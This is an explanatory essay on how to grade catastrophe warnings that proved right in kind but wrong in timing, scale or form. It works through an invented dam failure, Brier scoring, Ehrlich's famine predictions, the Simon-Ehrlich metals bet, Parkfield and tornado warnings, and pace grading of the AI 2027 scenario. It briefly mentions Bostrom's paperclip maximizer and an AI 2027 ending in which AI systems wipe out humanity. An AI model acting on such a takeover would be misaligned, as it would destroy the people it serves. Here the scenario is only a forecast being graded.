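# Partial credit for catastrophe warnings that were right in kind but wrong in timing or form

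## What it means for a warning to be partly right

A warning is a public statement that some specific harm is likely or possible, usually with a cause and often with a date. Many warnings of catastrophe turn out to be only partly right. The danger exists, but it arrives years late, kills far fewer people than the forecaster expected, or takes a form that nobody described. The question is whether such a warning deserves partial credit, meaning a grade between full success and full failure, and how to work out that grade.

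In March 2020, as COVID-19 spread, Axios' *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic* (2020) reported that the philosopher Toby Ord considered a bioengineered pandemic one of the two most likely causes of human extinction. Ord put the chance of an irreversible existential catastrophe by 2100 at 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 10,000 for natural ones. *Exaggerating the risks*, a blog post, disputes these figures. COVID-19 came nowhere near causing extinction, and its origin remains in dispute. An expert panel reporting to the World Health Organization judged that the evidence leans towards spillover from animals, but WHO (2025) kept every hypothesis open, including a laboratory leak, and Carlson's *Animal spillover?* (2026) described a renewed debate. It is unclear whether people who had warned mainly about engineered germs foresaw COVID-19.

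The other case is artificial intelligence. In a well-known thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* shaped the early debate, an AI with the harmless-looking goal of making exactly one million paper clips ends up turning the solar system into equipment for checking its count. Companies went on to build chatbots, and then agents, on top of language models, which first learn to imitate human text. According to AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025), these systems do not appear to be maximizers of any kind, but they carry serious risks of their own. Whether the older warnings were right about these systems depends on exactly what they were warnings of.

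### The parts of a warning

An invented warning is easier to analyze than a real one because no one's reputation depends on it. Suppose that in January 2010 an engineer inspects Fenmoor Dam, an earth dam above the town of Lowbridge. The engineer publishes a warning that the main embankment has a 70 percent chance of giving way before the end of 2020, because water seeping through it is carrying soil out of its core, and that the flood will kill about 500 people in Lowbridge.

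The deadline passes without the dam failing. In March 2023, seepage opens a channel through a smaller embankment on the far side of the reservoir. The water runs down the neighbouring valley and kills 60 people.

| Part | The engineer's warning | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | A flood from the reservoir kills people | A flood from the reservoir killed people |
| Mechanism | Seepage carries soil out of an embankment | Seepage carried soil out of an embankment |
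| Timing | Before the end of 2020 | March 2023 |
| Scale | About 500 deaths | 60 deaths |
| Form | The main embankment fails and the water hits Lowbridge | A side embankment failed and the water hit the next valley |
| Stated probability | 70 percent | Nothing to compare it with directly |

The mechanism is the process that is supposed to cause the harm. The form is the concrete shape the harm takes, including which structure, germ or computer system is involved and by which route. The border between harm and form is partly a matter of choice. A resident of Lowbridge might well insist that the harm in the warning was the flooding of Lowbridge, in which case the harm did not happen.

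Real warnings are seldom this complete. Most often they lack a probability and say only that something "may" happen. *Vague verbiage in forecasting* quotes the psychologist Philip Tetlock's example of a forecast that aliens may attack the Earth tomorrow, which would not be wrong if no attack came. Vague wording can also mislead people who are acting in good faith. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) recounts an example from the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961. The American joint chiefs of staff thought the plan had roughly a 30 percent chance of success and told President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance", which he allegedly took to mean better odds. Anyone grading a warning phrased like that must first guess how much the speaker was claiming.

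### Right in kind

A warning is right in kind when the mechanism it described proved real but its timing, scale or form was wrong. The Fenmoor warning was right in this sense because seepage did breach the reservoir and people did die, though later than predicted, in smaller numbers and in another valley. People disagree about how broadly to read "kind". The flood of 2023 fits the description "seepage will breach an embankment at Fenmoor", but it also fits "a dam will fail" and "neglected infrastructure will kill people", each easier to satisfy than the last.

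A warning can match what happened without being right in kind. If an earthquake had brought down the main embankment in 2018 and killed 500 people in Lowbridge, but the core had been sound, the warning would have been right about the harm, date, death toll and place. Its explanation would still have been wrong, and anyone who had spent money on stopping the seepage would have saved nobody. Nearly the opposite happened in 2023, when the explanation was right but the details were wrong. The distinction also matters to a bet between the astronomer Martin Rees and the psychologist Steven Pinker. According to UnHerd, Rees bet that "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties within a six-month period starting no later than the end of 2020. COVID-19 caused that many casualties in time, so whether Rees was right depends on where the virus came from.

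Luck is harder to spot, because a lucky warning can match events in its mechanism too. Suppose a hundred people each pick a different dam at random and announce that seepage will destroy it within ten years. If every dam has a 2 percent chance of failing that way, independently of the others, there is about an 87 percent chance that at least one person will be right. That person will have named the correct dam and cause while knowing nothing about either. In its record of a master class on forecasting that Tetlock taught, Edge (2015) makes the general point that it was statistically inevitable that someone would win, and someone did. Unlike the lucky guesser, the engineer had done an inspection. The engineer would presumably have written something else if the embankments had been dry, whereas the guesser would have published the same warning.

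Psychologists call a harm that nearly happened a close-call counterfactual. Suppose that in 2019 inspectors find a channel most of the way through the main embankment and drain the reservoir with days to spare. The mechanism was at work but the harm never came, so the warning does not count as right in kind in the sense above, though it may still have been a very good warning. People grant near misses selectively, however. Collins, in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, summarises a project in which Tetlock collected experts' political and economic predictions for almost 20 years. Experts whose predictions failed commonly claimed that the event had almost occurred, but hardly any of them offered the same excuse for others whose predictions had failed. The inspectors at Fenmoor could photograph the channel, whereas a war or revolution that almost broke out usually leaves much weaker evidence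 of how close it came.

### Why one event cannot refute a probability

The engineer gave the dam a 70 percent chance of failing by 2020, and therefore a 30 percent chance of surviving. The dam survived, but this does not contradict the estimate, because events with a 30 percent chance happen often. A single event can refute a stated probability only if that probability was 0 or 100 percent and the opposite occurred. Similarly, a century without a catastrophe from an engineered pandemic would fit Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 almost as well as it would fit an estimate of 1 in 10,000.

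Some thinkers have concluded that probabilities for one-off events make no sense. Mellers and colleagues list John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes among the sceptics. The usual reply, from Bayesians, is that such a probability expresses how strongly a person believes something given the evidence, and that these beliefs guide decisions whether or not anyone writes them down.

A single forecast can still be scored. The standard measure is the Brier score, devised by Glenn Brier of the United States Weather Bureau. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. The engineer gave a probability of 0.7 that the dam would fail by the end of 2020. It did not, so the score is (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. If the dam had failed by then, the score would have been (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. A colleague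 who said 50 percent would have scored 0.25 either way.

Two versions of this score are in use, and they are sometimes confused. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, added up the squared gaps for every possible outcome, both "fails" and "stands". For a yes-or-no question, that doubles the figures above and makes the worst possible score 2 instead of 1. Mellers and colleagues set out Brier's formula for a 60 percent forecast but print the results of the one-outcome version, 0.16 and 0.36. Brier's formula gives 0.32 and 0.72.

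On the question as worded, the engineer scored worse than the person who shrugged. That is weak evidence about which of them understood the dam better. If the true chance of failure was 70 percent, an engineer who reported exactly that would still get a Brier score of 0.49 the three times in ten that the dam held.

Scores become informative as they accumulate. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) states that judging a forecasting system requires an archive of forecasts and outcomes. Brier worked through ten rain forecasts that together scored 0.19 on the two-outcome scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who couldn't tell them apart and gave rain a 30 percent chance every time would have scored 0.42. How far a score falls below this no-skill baseline shows the forecaster's skill. A longer series also makes it possible to check calibration, which is whether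 things a forecaster calls 10 percent likely happen about 10 percent of the time. In a set of 85 rain forecasts that Brier tabulated, rain followed only half of those that had put its chance at 80 percent or more, a pattern of overconfidence that no single forecast could have revealed.

Pandemics are too rare for anyone to judge a forecaster's probabilities on pandemics alone. Mellers and colleagues describe a partial solution, pooling forecasts about unlike events. Their Good Judgment Project, a team in forecasting tournaments that an American intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015, studied over a million forecasts about more than 500 separate events, each of them unique. The tournaments ranked teams by Brier scores averaged over people, days and questions. This method measures forecasters' overall accuracy, but it doesn't establish whether any one of their probabilities was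 right.

### What a grade is for

*What is a good forecast?* (Murphy, 1993) separates three ways a weather forecast can be good: consistency (whether it matches what the forecaster really thinks), quality (whether it matches what happens) and value (whether people who act on it benefit). Outsiders can rarely check consistency. Brooks and Doswell (1996) had to leave it out of their study of weather forecasts, and the private beliefs of someone who warns about pandemics are no easier to inspect. Value depends on things outside the warning, such as what the precautions cost and whether anybody took them. Only quality concerns how well the warning matched events, and even a grade for quality can serve different purposes.

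One purpose of assessing a warning is to judge whether its statement was true. The main embankment did not fail by the end of 2020, which is all a person settling a bet needs to know.

Another approach is to judge the theory behind the statement, here the theory that seepage was hollowing out the embankments at Fenmoor. A failed prediction does not necessarily refute a theory, because the prediction also rests on side assumptions that may be wrong. The engineer may have assumed that the operator would keep the reservoir full. If the operator kept it half empty from 2014, the theory could be right even though the date was wrong. But a defender can always find some such excuse. Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* describes the test that Popper, the philosopher of science, proposed for these excuses, which is that a legitimate repair yields new predictions that could themselves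 fail. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's laws implied, astronomers supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it, calculated that planet's position, and found Neptune in 1846. Popper thought that defenders of Marxism, by contrast, explained away the survival of capitalism without offering new predictions to test. The engineer's excuse passes if it yields a prediction that can be checked, for instance that seepage at Fenmoor should rise and fall with the water level.

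Credentials are a poor guide to whom to trust next time. Tetlock's experts had on average 12 years of experience in their fields and, by Collins's account, barely beat a rule that gave each of three possible answers the same probability. Long track records are a better guide. Mellers and colleagues found that the top 2 percent of forecasters in one year stayed highly accurate in later years, across hundreds of questions, which is unlikely to be luck. Someone known for a single large warning has no such record, so a grader has to rely on what that one case shows about the person's reasoning. How much to trust someone also depends on the question. After 2023, a town with an ageing earth dam might sensibly hire the Fenmoor engineer to look for seepage but consult someone else about when to evacuate.

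The five main ways of grading warnings measure different things. Strict scoring and grading by closeness both measure the accuracy of the statement. Strict scoring gives credit only if the warning came true as worded and by its deadline, while grading by closeness gradually reduces the credit as the real date and size move away from the predicted ones. Scoring by parts gives separate marks for mechanism, timing, scale and form and then combines them, so part of the grade reflects the theory behind the warning. Comparison with rival views tests the theory itself, based on how probable each view made the events that followed. Grading by preparations depends on whether the precautions that fitted the warning would have helped against the danger that came, which matters most to people deciding whose advice to act on next.

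## Grading only what the warning said

Strict scoring gives credit only for warnings that came true as worded and on time, so the Fenmoor engineer gets none for the flood of 2023.

The first reason to grade this harshly is hindsight. Once people know where the water went, they can easily reread the engineer's warning as one about seepage in general. A hostile reader can distort it in the other direction, for instance by treating "about 500" as a promise of at least 500. Grading by the terms the engineer fixed in January 2010 rules out both readings.

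Fixed terms also make it possible to compare forecasters. Two engineers who each estimate the chance that the main embankment will fail by the end of 2020 have answered the same question, so anyone can rank them. Forecasting tournaments like the ones the Good Judgment Project entered depend on this. A common test for a tournament question is whether a clairvoyant who could see the future, but not read the question writer's mind, could answer it. Two people making a public bet must similarly agree on terms, though loose wording can still lead to a dispute, as it did between Rees and Pinker.

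A further argument comes from Popper, who held that a successful prediction supports a theory only if it was risky, meaning that people who did not accept the theory would have expected it to fail. Einstein's general theory of relativity implied that the sun's gravity would bend starlight by a particular amount, and astronomers' measurements during the 1919 eclipse could have contradicted it. Popper contrasted relativity with the psychology of Freud and Adler, whose followers could explain anything a patient did.

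The environmental scientist Donella Meadows (1991) described a bet that shows what it means for a warning to risk being wrong. In the summer of 1990 James Hansen, the head of a NASA climate institute, offered to bet that 1990, 1991 or 1992 would be the warmest year on record. To win, he needed a single year to set records for the land surface, the ocean surface and the lower atmosphere. Hugh Ellsaesser, a climatologist who doubted greenhouse warming, put up $100, lost within six months and thought Hansen had "lucked out". Thermometer records of global temperature then went back about 110 years. In a climate with no trend, the hottest of 113 years would fall among the last three less than 3 percent of the time. The 1980s had been warm, so even a sceptic should have given Hansen better odds than that, but his claim could still easily have failed.

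### Ehrlich's famines

In *The Population Bomb*, the biologist Paul Ehrlich (1968) made a much riskier prediction. He opened the book by declaring that the battle to feed humanity was over, that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s whatever anyone did, and that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate. He argued that population in poor countries was outgrowing food production. He pointed to 1966, when the world gained some 70 million people but food production did not keep up, leaving each person with 2 percent less to eat.

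The famines of the 1970s did not kill anywhere near hundreds of millions of people. According to bne IntelliNews' *Famines kill far fewer people than they used to* (2025), which cites the research site Our World in Data, famines commonly killed over 10 million people a decade until the middle of the twentieth century, and did so again in the 1960s. The toll has since dropped to between 1 and 2 million a decade. The death rate also fell, from 17 per 1,000 people in 1960 to 7 in 2019, according to the Washington Examiner's *The dark legacy of Paul Ehrlich's Population Bomb*.

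Ehrlich died in March 2026, and the obituaries revived an old argument about what to call these forecasts. The New York Times called them "premature". The Washington Examiner rejected that word, arguing that most of them were simply wrong. Stanford Magazine's *Biologist Who Warned About Population Growth* recorded the complaint that Ehrlich never admitted his forecasts might have been premature or wrong. In *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything* (2026), Demsas gave Ehrlich credit for being so specific, but objected that a tribute in a leading scientific journal had put "failed predictions" in quotation marks. A strict grader sides with Demsas, because Ehrlich named a decade and a premature forecast therefore counts as wrong.

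But even a strict grader has to decide which sentence to grade. Elsewhere in the book, Ehrlich predicted large-scale famines "in the next decade or so" and admitted that their exact scale was hard to guess. In another passage, he wrote that massive famines would come by the early 1980s at the latest, but only if the pessimists were correct. Bangladesh suffered a serious famine in 1974, so a defender could argue that the version without a number came true. The sensible rule is to grade the most prominent and definite version, here the one on the opening page, although the wording itself doesn't require that choice.

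### The bet on five metals

Ehrlich had also written that a gambler should take even money that England would not exist in 2000. The economist Julian Simon, who thought human ingenuity would overcome shortages, offered to accept that bet. As a more realistic alternative, he offered to bet $10,000 that the cost of raw materials would not rise in the long run. The other side could pick any materials and any date more than a year away.

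Ehrlich and two colleagues, John Harte and John Holdren, chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and a ten-year period starting in September 1980. They worked out how much of each metal $200 would buy. If the bundle cost more in 1990, after inflation, Simon would pay them the difference, and if it cost less, they would pay him. According to HumanProgress' *Luck or Insight*, Simon cut the stake to $1,000, arguing that the principle mattered more than the money.

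The inflation-adjusted prices of all five metals fell, and the bundle lost about 58 percent of its real value. In the autumn of 1990, Simon received a cheque from Ehrlich for $576.07, with a sheet of metal prices and no note, as Weeks (2014) recounts in a review of Paul Sabin's book *The Bet*.

In remarks that Meadows quotes, Ehrlich said that the bet meant nothing and compared Simon to someone who jumps off the Empire State Building and says while passing the tenth floor that things are going well so far. Ehrlich thought the metals would eventually become more expensive, but he worried more about the planet's shrinking capacity to absorb what people do to it. A strict grader would not change the grade for any of this, because "eventually" has no deadline and the comparison assumes that disaster was coming, which was the point in dispute.

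A better objection is that the price of metal was the wrong thing to bet on. Meadows reports the argument that prices are almost no guide to physical scarcity until a resource has nearly run out, and that Ehrlich should have bet on something like the grade of ore being mined. Such figures were hard to get. Lawn (2010), in *On the Ehrlich-Simon bet*, argues that prices reflect how scarce resources are relative to one another, not how much of them is left, and concludes that Simon was lucky. If that is right, the bet was a poor test of either theory. But Ehrlich could have raised the same objection in 1980, and he accepted the terms instead. The claim that those five metals would cost more by 1990 was false, regardless of its relevance to the future of humanity.

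### How much one decade owes to luck

Simon may also have been lucky with the date. As Meadows notes, mineral prices were at a peak in 1980 because the second oil shock had pushed up the cost of everything that takes a lot of energy to produce.

Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill*, tested this by rerunning the bet from every possible starting year. Using inflation-adjusted prices for the same five metals from 1900 to 2008, they imagined spending an equal sum on each metal at the start of each period and calculated what the bundle was worth ten years later. They then did the same for 25-year periods.

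| | Ten-year bets | 25-year bets |
|---|---|---|
| Number of periods | 99 | 84 |
| Share that Ehrlich would have won | 61.6 percent | 59.5 percent |
| Average return to Ehrlich | 12.8 percent | 15.0 percent |
| Best period for Ehrlich | 1998–2008 | 1983–2008 |

The real bet ran from 1980 to 1990, which was among the 15 worst of the 99 ten-year periods for Ehrlich. If the two had made the same bet in 1998, Ehrlich would have collected more than in any other ten-year period in the data.

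These results do not show that Ehrlich was right. The periods overlap heavily (1980–1990 and 1981–1991 share nine years), and the whole span contains only ten separate decades. Kiel and colleagues cite an earlier study of separate decades, which found that Simon would have won five of the ten. A single period can also change the average substantially. In a draft that Kiel and colleagues (2009) circulated a year earlier, with prices up to 2007, the average return over 98 ten-year periods was 10.5 percent. If the other figures were unchanged, the decade from 1998 to 2008 must have returned well over 200 percent to raise that average to 12.8 percent.

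Someone who knew the 61.6 percent figure in advance and gave Ehrlich that chance of winning in every period would have had an average Brier score of about 0.237, barely better than the 0.25 for saying 50 percent every time. The price history therefore helps little, and a ten-year bet on these metals was not far from a coin toss. Econlib's *A Longer Term Simon-Ehrlich Bet* notes that Simon always admitted he could lose the bet.

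The stakes were also lopsided. *Better lucky than good* treats the wager as a short sale, in which the seller profits if prices fall and loses if they rise. Ehrlich's group could lose at most $1,000, since prices cannot fall below zero, but Simon's possible loss had no limit. The size of the cheque therefore reflected how far prices had moved, which is more than a strict grader asks for, but it was no better a guide to whose theory was sound.

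### The penalty on detail

Asking many questions instead of one would even out the luck, but strict scoring would still punish detail. Suppose the Fenmoor engineer makes five claims about the next flood from the reservoir: seepage will cause it, the main embankment will be the one that fails, it will happen before the end of 2020, the water will hit Lowbridge, and between 400 and 600 people will die. If each claim has an 80 percent chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. With ten such claims, it would be about 11 percent.

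A rival who says only that the reservoir will flood somebody one day is much more likely to be right, but tells the town much less. If the grader marks each warning only as true or false, the rival will usually get the better score.

In real warnings the details are rarely independent. If the main embankment fails, the water almost has to run down to Lowbridge, so the second and fourth claims are nearly always both true or both false. The penalty for adding details is therefore often smaller than multiplying the probabilities would imply, though adding a detail can never make the whole statement more likely. Five claims at 80 percent each could have a joint chance anywhere from zero, if exactly one was false in every case, to 80 percent, if they were always all true or all false.

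Ehrlich seems to have seen the problem. The book contains three future scenarios. In one, smog kills 90,000 people in Los Angeles, a Chinese-backed junta takes over Mexico, and a nuclear war leaves the northern two-thirds of the Earth uninhabitable. Ehrlich called the scenarios possibilities rather than predictions and said that none of them would "come true as stated", but insisted that they showed the kinds of disasters to come. Because of this disclaimer, a strict grader can't grade the most detailed pages of the book.

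In the same chapter, Ehrlich wrote that it was "not inconceivable" that a "super flu" would someday appear, either naturally or through the escape of a strain created for biological warfare. No outcome could have proved that warning false. His famine forecast failed, but it gave readers far more information about what he expected.

### Giving each claim its own probability

Defenders of strict scoring reasonably reply that the engineer should attach a probability to each claim and the grader should score each claim separately. If the engineer says 80 percent for each of five claims and four come true, the Brier scores are 0.04 for each hit and 0.64 for the miss. The average is 0.16, better than the 0.25 a colleague would get by saying 50 percent for every claim. This scoring rewards the engineer for adding detail, provided the details are mostly right.

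At Fenmoor, the engineer was right that seepage would cause the flood but wrong on the other four claims, so the engineer's average would be 0.52, about twice as bad as the colleague's. Scoring each claim separately removes the penalty for offering details but still penalizes being too sure of them. It also requires a flood, because without one nobody can say whether the water would have reached Lowbridge.

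The reply works only when people answer the same questions. Someone who gives a 99 percent chance that at least one dam somewhere in the world will fail in the next ten years will almost certainly get a near-perfect score without saying anything new. Tournament organisers prevent this by setting the questions, but people who issue public warnings choose what to predict.

The larger difficulty is that most historical warnings came without probabilities. The odds Ehrlich gives for India's harvests come from another expert, Louis Bean, who thought the chances were two to one that grain production would stay between 88 and 96 million tons for the next two to three years. Bean's score would be 0.11 if production stayed in that range and 0.44 if it did not. For the famine forecast, Ehrlich wrote only that being wrong was "highly unlikely", so a grader has to guess the probability he meant. A guess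 of 80 percent gives a score of 0.64, and 95 percent gives 0.90. Both scores are far worse than a coin toss would get, so the choice between them doesn't change the verdict on Ehrlich.

The grader's interpretation matters far more with a phrase like "not inconceivable", which might mean 1 percent to one reader and 30 percent to another. Stated odds can mislead too. Ehrlich gave even odds that England would disappear, which earns a Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better). That is much better than the famine forecast, but nearly everyone else would have put the chance close to zero and scored close to zero. If a warning gives no odds, a grader who refuses to guess them must treat every sentence as a claim of certainty, which brings back the penalty on detail.

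## Credit for being close in time and size

A strict grader would give the Fenmoor engineer the same mark whether the flood came three years after the deadline, thirty years after it or never. Grading by closeness takes off more credit the larger the error. Meteorologists have worked this idea out in detail because strict scoring gave low marks to forecasts they could see were good.

### Storms in slightly the wrong place

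Suppose a weather model forecasts a thunderstorm and the storm strikes 10 kilometres east of the forecast location. A grader who compares the forecast map with the radar map square by square will record two errors, a false alarm where the model put the storm and a miss where the storm was. Meteorologists call this the double penalty, and *Skillful Thunderstorm Forecasts Learned Directly from Observations* (2026) gives this example of it. A model that forecast no storm would have made only one error. *A dataset of one-dimensional idealized probabilistic fields* (2026) points out that such scoring therefore favours forecasting no event over making a forecast that is slightly off.

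The same thing happens with dates. An engineer who says in 2010 that a dam will fail in 2020 makes two errors if it fails in 2023, a false alarm for 2020 and a miss for 2023. A colleague who never mentions the dam makes only the second error.

Another common score, the average squared gap between forecast and observation, penalizes bold forecasts in a similar way. Suppose the weather, measured as a departure from normal, has a standard deviation of 1, and the forecasts have a standard deviation of s and a correlation of r with the weather. The average squared error is then 1 + s² − 2rs, which is smallest when s equals r. If r is 0.5, forecasts with realistic swings (s = 1) have an error of 1, the same as predicting normal weather every day (s = 0). Halving the swings reduces the error to 0.75. According to *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (2025), training an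 AI weather model to minimize this error pushes it towards unrealistically smooth maps for the same reason.

The problem grew as weather models became more detailed. *Intercomparison of spatial forecast verification methods* (Gilleland, Ahijevych and colleagues, 2009) explains that these models' storms looked more realistic but often got poor marks on traditional scores. One remedy is a neighbourhood score, which is based on whether a storm occurred near each square of the map. The version in *Skillful Thunderstorm Forecasts Learned Directly from Observations* uses squares about 3 kilometres wide and expands every storm, forecast or real, by a block 11 squares across. After this expansion, squares covered by both a forecast storm and a real one are hits, those covered only by a forecast storm are false alarms, and those covered only by a real storm are misses. The score is hits divided by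 the total of hits, false alarms and misses.

For a storm that fills a single square, the forecast and real blocks each contain 121 squares. If the forecast is three squares too far west, the blocks share 88 squares and each contains 33 that the other doesn't. The score is the 88 shared squares divided by the 154 squares covered in total, or 0.57. The scores for other distances follow.

| Distance between forecast and real storm | Square-by-square score | Neighbourhood score |
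|---|---|---|
| 0 km | 1 | 1 |
| 9 km | 0 | 0.57 |
| 18 km | 0 | 0.29 |
| 33 km or more | 0 | 0 |

Some neighbourhood scores also pool nearby time steps, so a forecast loses only part of its credit if the storm arrives an hour late. *Investigating How the Fractions Skill Score and Brier Divergence Skill Score* (2026) cautions that these scores may not all handle the double penalty equally well. For a dated warning, the equivalent is a tolerance window, the span around the predicted date within which an event still counts as a hit. Its width should depend partly on the lead time. At longer lead times, even cyclones and weather fronts can be far from their forecast positions, according to *Spatial verification of global precipitation forecasts* (2024). A warning issued ten years ahead should presumably get a wider window than one issued the week before.

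Object-based scores treat each forecast storm as a separate object and compare it with the real one. The best known is probably SAL, which Wernli and colleagues published in 2008. It gives separate marks for structure (whether the rain fell in small, intense cells or broad sheets), amplitude (how much rain fell over the whole region) and location. The amplitude mark is the forecast total minus the real total, divided by the average of the two. It runs from −2 to 2, with 0 for a perfect forecast and 1 for a forecast of three times the real total.

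This formula also works for death tolls. The Fenmoor engineer expected 500 deaths and there were 60, so the mark is 440 ÷ 280, or 1.57, which is poor but not the worst possible. Ehrlich expected hundreds of millions of famine deaths in the 1970s. Even if that meant only 200 million, and the real toll was 2 million, his mark is 1.96, so he gets very little credit for size. He gets none for timing, because a famine on that scale has never come and there is no date from which to measure his error.

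A displaced forecast can also be nearly perfect for one person and useless to another. A poster by Gilleland (2024) reproduces an example in which the forecast storm misses the watershed one user cares about, but another user, who is planning a flight, can still tell from the forecast to change course. At Fenmoor, an insurer covering every valley below the reservoir might call the engineer's warning a near miss, even though it did not warn the people in the valley that flooded.

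### Tornado warnings that almost came true

The US National Weather Service issues each tornado warning for a county or part of one, for a limited time. If nobody confirms a tornado in that place and period, the warning counts as a false alarm. By this rule, 76 percent of the tornado warnings issued in 2003 were false alarms. In *False Alarms and Close Calls* (2007), Lindsey Barnes and colleagues objected that the rule gives forecasters no credit for near misses, so a warning that misses by two minutes gets the same grade as one that misses by two hours.

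They proposed five grades instead: unwarned, under-warned, perfectly warned, over-warned and falsely warned. The grade depends on how far off the warning was in intensity, location and time. Unlike a single score, this scale preserves the direction of the error. But it doesn't specify which area to grade. In 2023 the engineer's warning left the next valley unwarned and Lowbridge falsely warned. The reservoir as a whole was over-warned, because far fewer people died than the engineer had expected.

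*Tornado False Alarms on Days with No Reported Tornadoes* (Hannah Barnes, Brotzge and Erickson, 2009) gives some idea of how many false alarms were near misses. It examined 13,593 false alarms from 2000 to 2004. The local forecast office confirmed no tornado anywhere in its area that day in 4,300 cases, or 31.6 percent, and at least one in the other 9,293. If the same proportions held in 2003, about 24 percent of that year's warnings came true as issued, 52 percent were wrong but fell on a day with a tornado somewhere in the office's area, and 24 percent were wrong and fell on a day with none.

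"The same day, somewhere in the area" is a very generous definition of close. On 15 September 2004, as Hurricane Ivan approached the coast, the office in Tallahassee issued 70 false alarms and confirmed 18 tornadoes. All 70 count as near misses by this definition, including any that were hours late or several counties away. On the other hand, a few of the false alarms were probably correct warnings, because weak or short-lived tornadoes in rural areas often go unconfirmed.

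### Windows of months and years

Economists use tolerance windows to test possible warning signs of financial crises. In *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises*, Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart (1998) tracked monthly figures such as exports and foreign reserves. They treated an indicator as giving a signal when it crossed a set threshold, and counted the signal as good if a currency crisis followed within 24 months. Other economists later used the same method for banking crises.

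They compared indicators by dividing how often each one signalled in quiet periods by how often it signalled in the 24 months before a crisis. An indicator that signalled in 10 percent of quiet months and 30 percent of pre-crisis months would have a ratio of 0.33. One that signalled at random would do so equally often in both, giving a ratio of 1, so only indicators with ratios well below 1 are useful.

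With a window like this, a signal still earns full credit if the crisis comes in the 24th month and none if it comes in the 25th, although it is almost equally informative in both cases. Reducing the credit gradually, as the neighbourhood score does, removes this jump. The grader must still choose how quickly to reduce it, and should choose before knowing what happened.

The earthquake forecast for Parkfield, a small community on the San Andreas fault in California, shows how much depends on this choice. Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 had struck there in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, an average of one every 22 years. In *The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment* (1985), Bakun and Lindh of the United States Geological Survey predicted that the next one would come around 1988. The Survey gave it a 95 percent chance of coming before 1993, and scientists installed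 instruments throughout the area to record it.

The magnitude 6.0 earthquake came on 28 September 2004, more than 11 years past the deadline. It broke much the same stretch of the fault as its predecessors, so the forecast was right about place and size. Its timing was a miss if the window is five years on either side of 1988, but a hit if the window is 20 years. How much the delay should count against the theory of regular earthquakes is a separate question, which depends on how likely the theory made a delay that long.

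### How fast *AI 2027* is coming true

If a warning describes a series of dated steps, a grader can compare the pace of events with the predicted pace, instead of measuring how far off a single date was. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed scenario in which companies automate computer programming, then AI research, and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. In one of its two endings, AI systems then wipe out humanity. Kokotajlo and colleagues later clarified that 2027 was the year they considered most likely when they published, but that each of their median estimates was somewhat later.

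The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, grades it with a pace multiplier, the speed of real events divided by the speed the scenario predicted. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) put the overall multiplier at about 0.65, but individual predictions varied widely. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025 instead of June, about six months after the scenario's April publication instead of two, for a multiplier of roughly one-third. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in software, the scenario had the best score rising from 72 to 85 percent by the middle of 2025, but it rose only to 74.5 percent.

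Combining such different results into one number requires choosing how to weight them. The AI Futures Project grouped the predictions into categories and then combined the categories, which gave figures between 0.58 and 0.66. Counting each prediction equally would have given a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84. These figures are higher because 7 of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, where growth was mostly on pace. As an invented example, suppose all seven ran at 1.0 and the other eight, in four categories, ran at 0.55. The average over predictions would be 0.76, but the average over the five categories would be 0.64.

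The group preferred categories because it considers computing power less informative about the pace of AI than measures of what AI can do, and because it didn't want one topic to supply almost half the grade. That is sensible, but someone who thought computing power mattered most could defend the higher figure.

What the scenario had predicted was also open to dispute. One measure was the length of programming task that AI systems can complete 80 percent of the time. Progress on this measure was 1.04 times as fast as in a central trajectory from the group's April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the curve on the graph the group had shared, which contained an error. A strict grader would use the graph, because that is what readers saw.

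By August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put the overall pace at roughly 70 to 90 percent. Part of the increase may reflect faster progress, but the two grades cover different sets of predictions. The AI Futures Project had dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the software test on which the scenario did badly, and the late-2025 predictions about computing power. The worst remaining error was about public attention to AI, which a survey showed had not risen. That prediction was fair to grade, but it is weak evidence of how fast the technology was advancing.

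Dividing the predicted wait by the multiplier gives the revised wait, and so the new date. At three-quarters speed, an event that a scenario places 24 months ahead will take 24 ÷ 0.75 = 32 months, making it eight months late. The AI Futures Project made the same calculation for the point at which a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones. The scenario put this about 21 months after publication, at the start of 2027. A multiplier of 0.75 moves it to the middle of 2027, and one of 0.60 to early 2028.

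The multiplier depends on the date from which the wait is measured. The Parkfield earthquake was expected 22 years after the previous one in 1966 but came after 38, which gives a multiplier of about 0.58. If the wait is measured from the forecast in 1985, the earthquake was expected within three years and took more than 19, so the multiplier falls to about 0.15. For a scenario, the natural starting point is publication, since the author already knew what had happened before then.

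The calculation also assumes a constant pace. In February, assuming that progress would continue at 0.65 times the scenario's pace put the rise from automated programming to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029. But the AI Futures Project expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, so it adjusted the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

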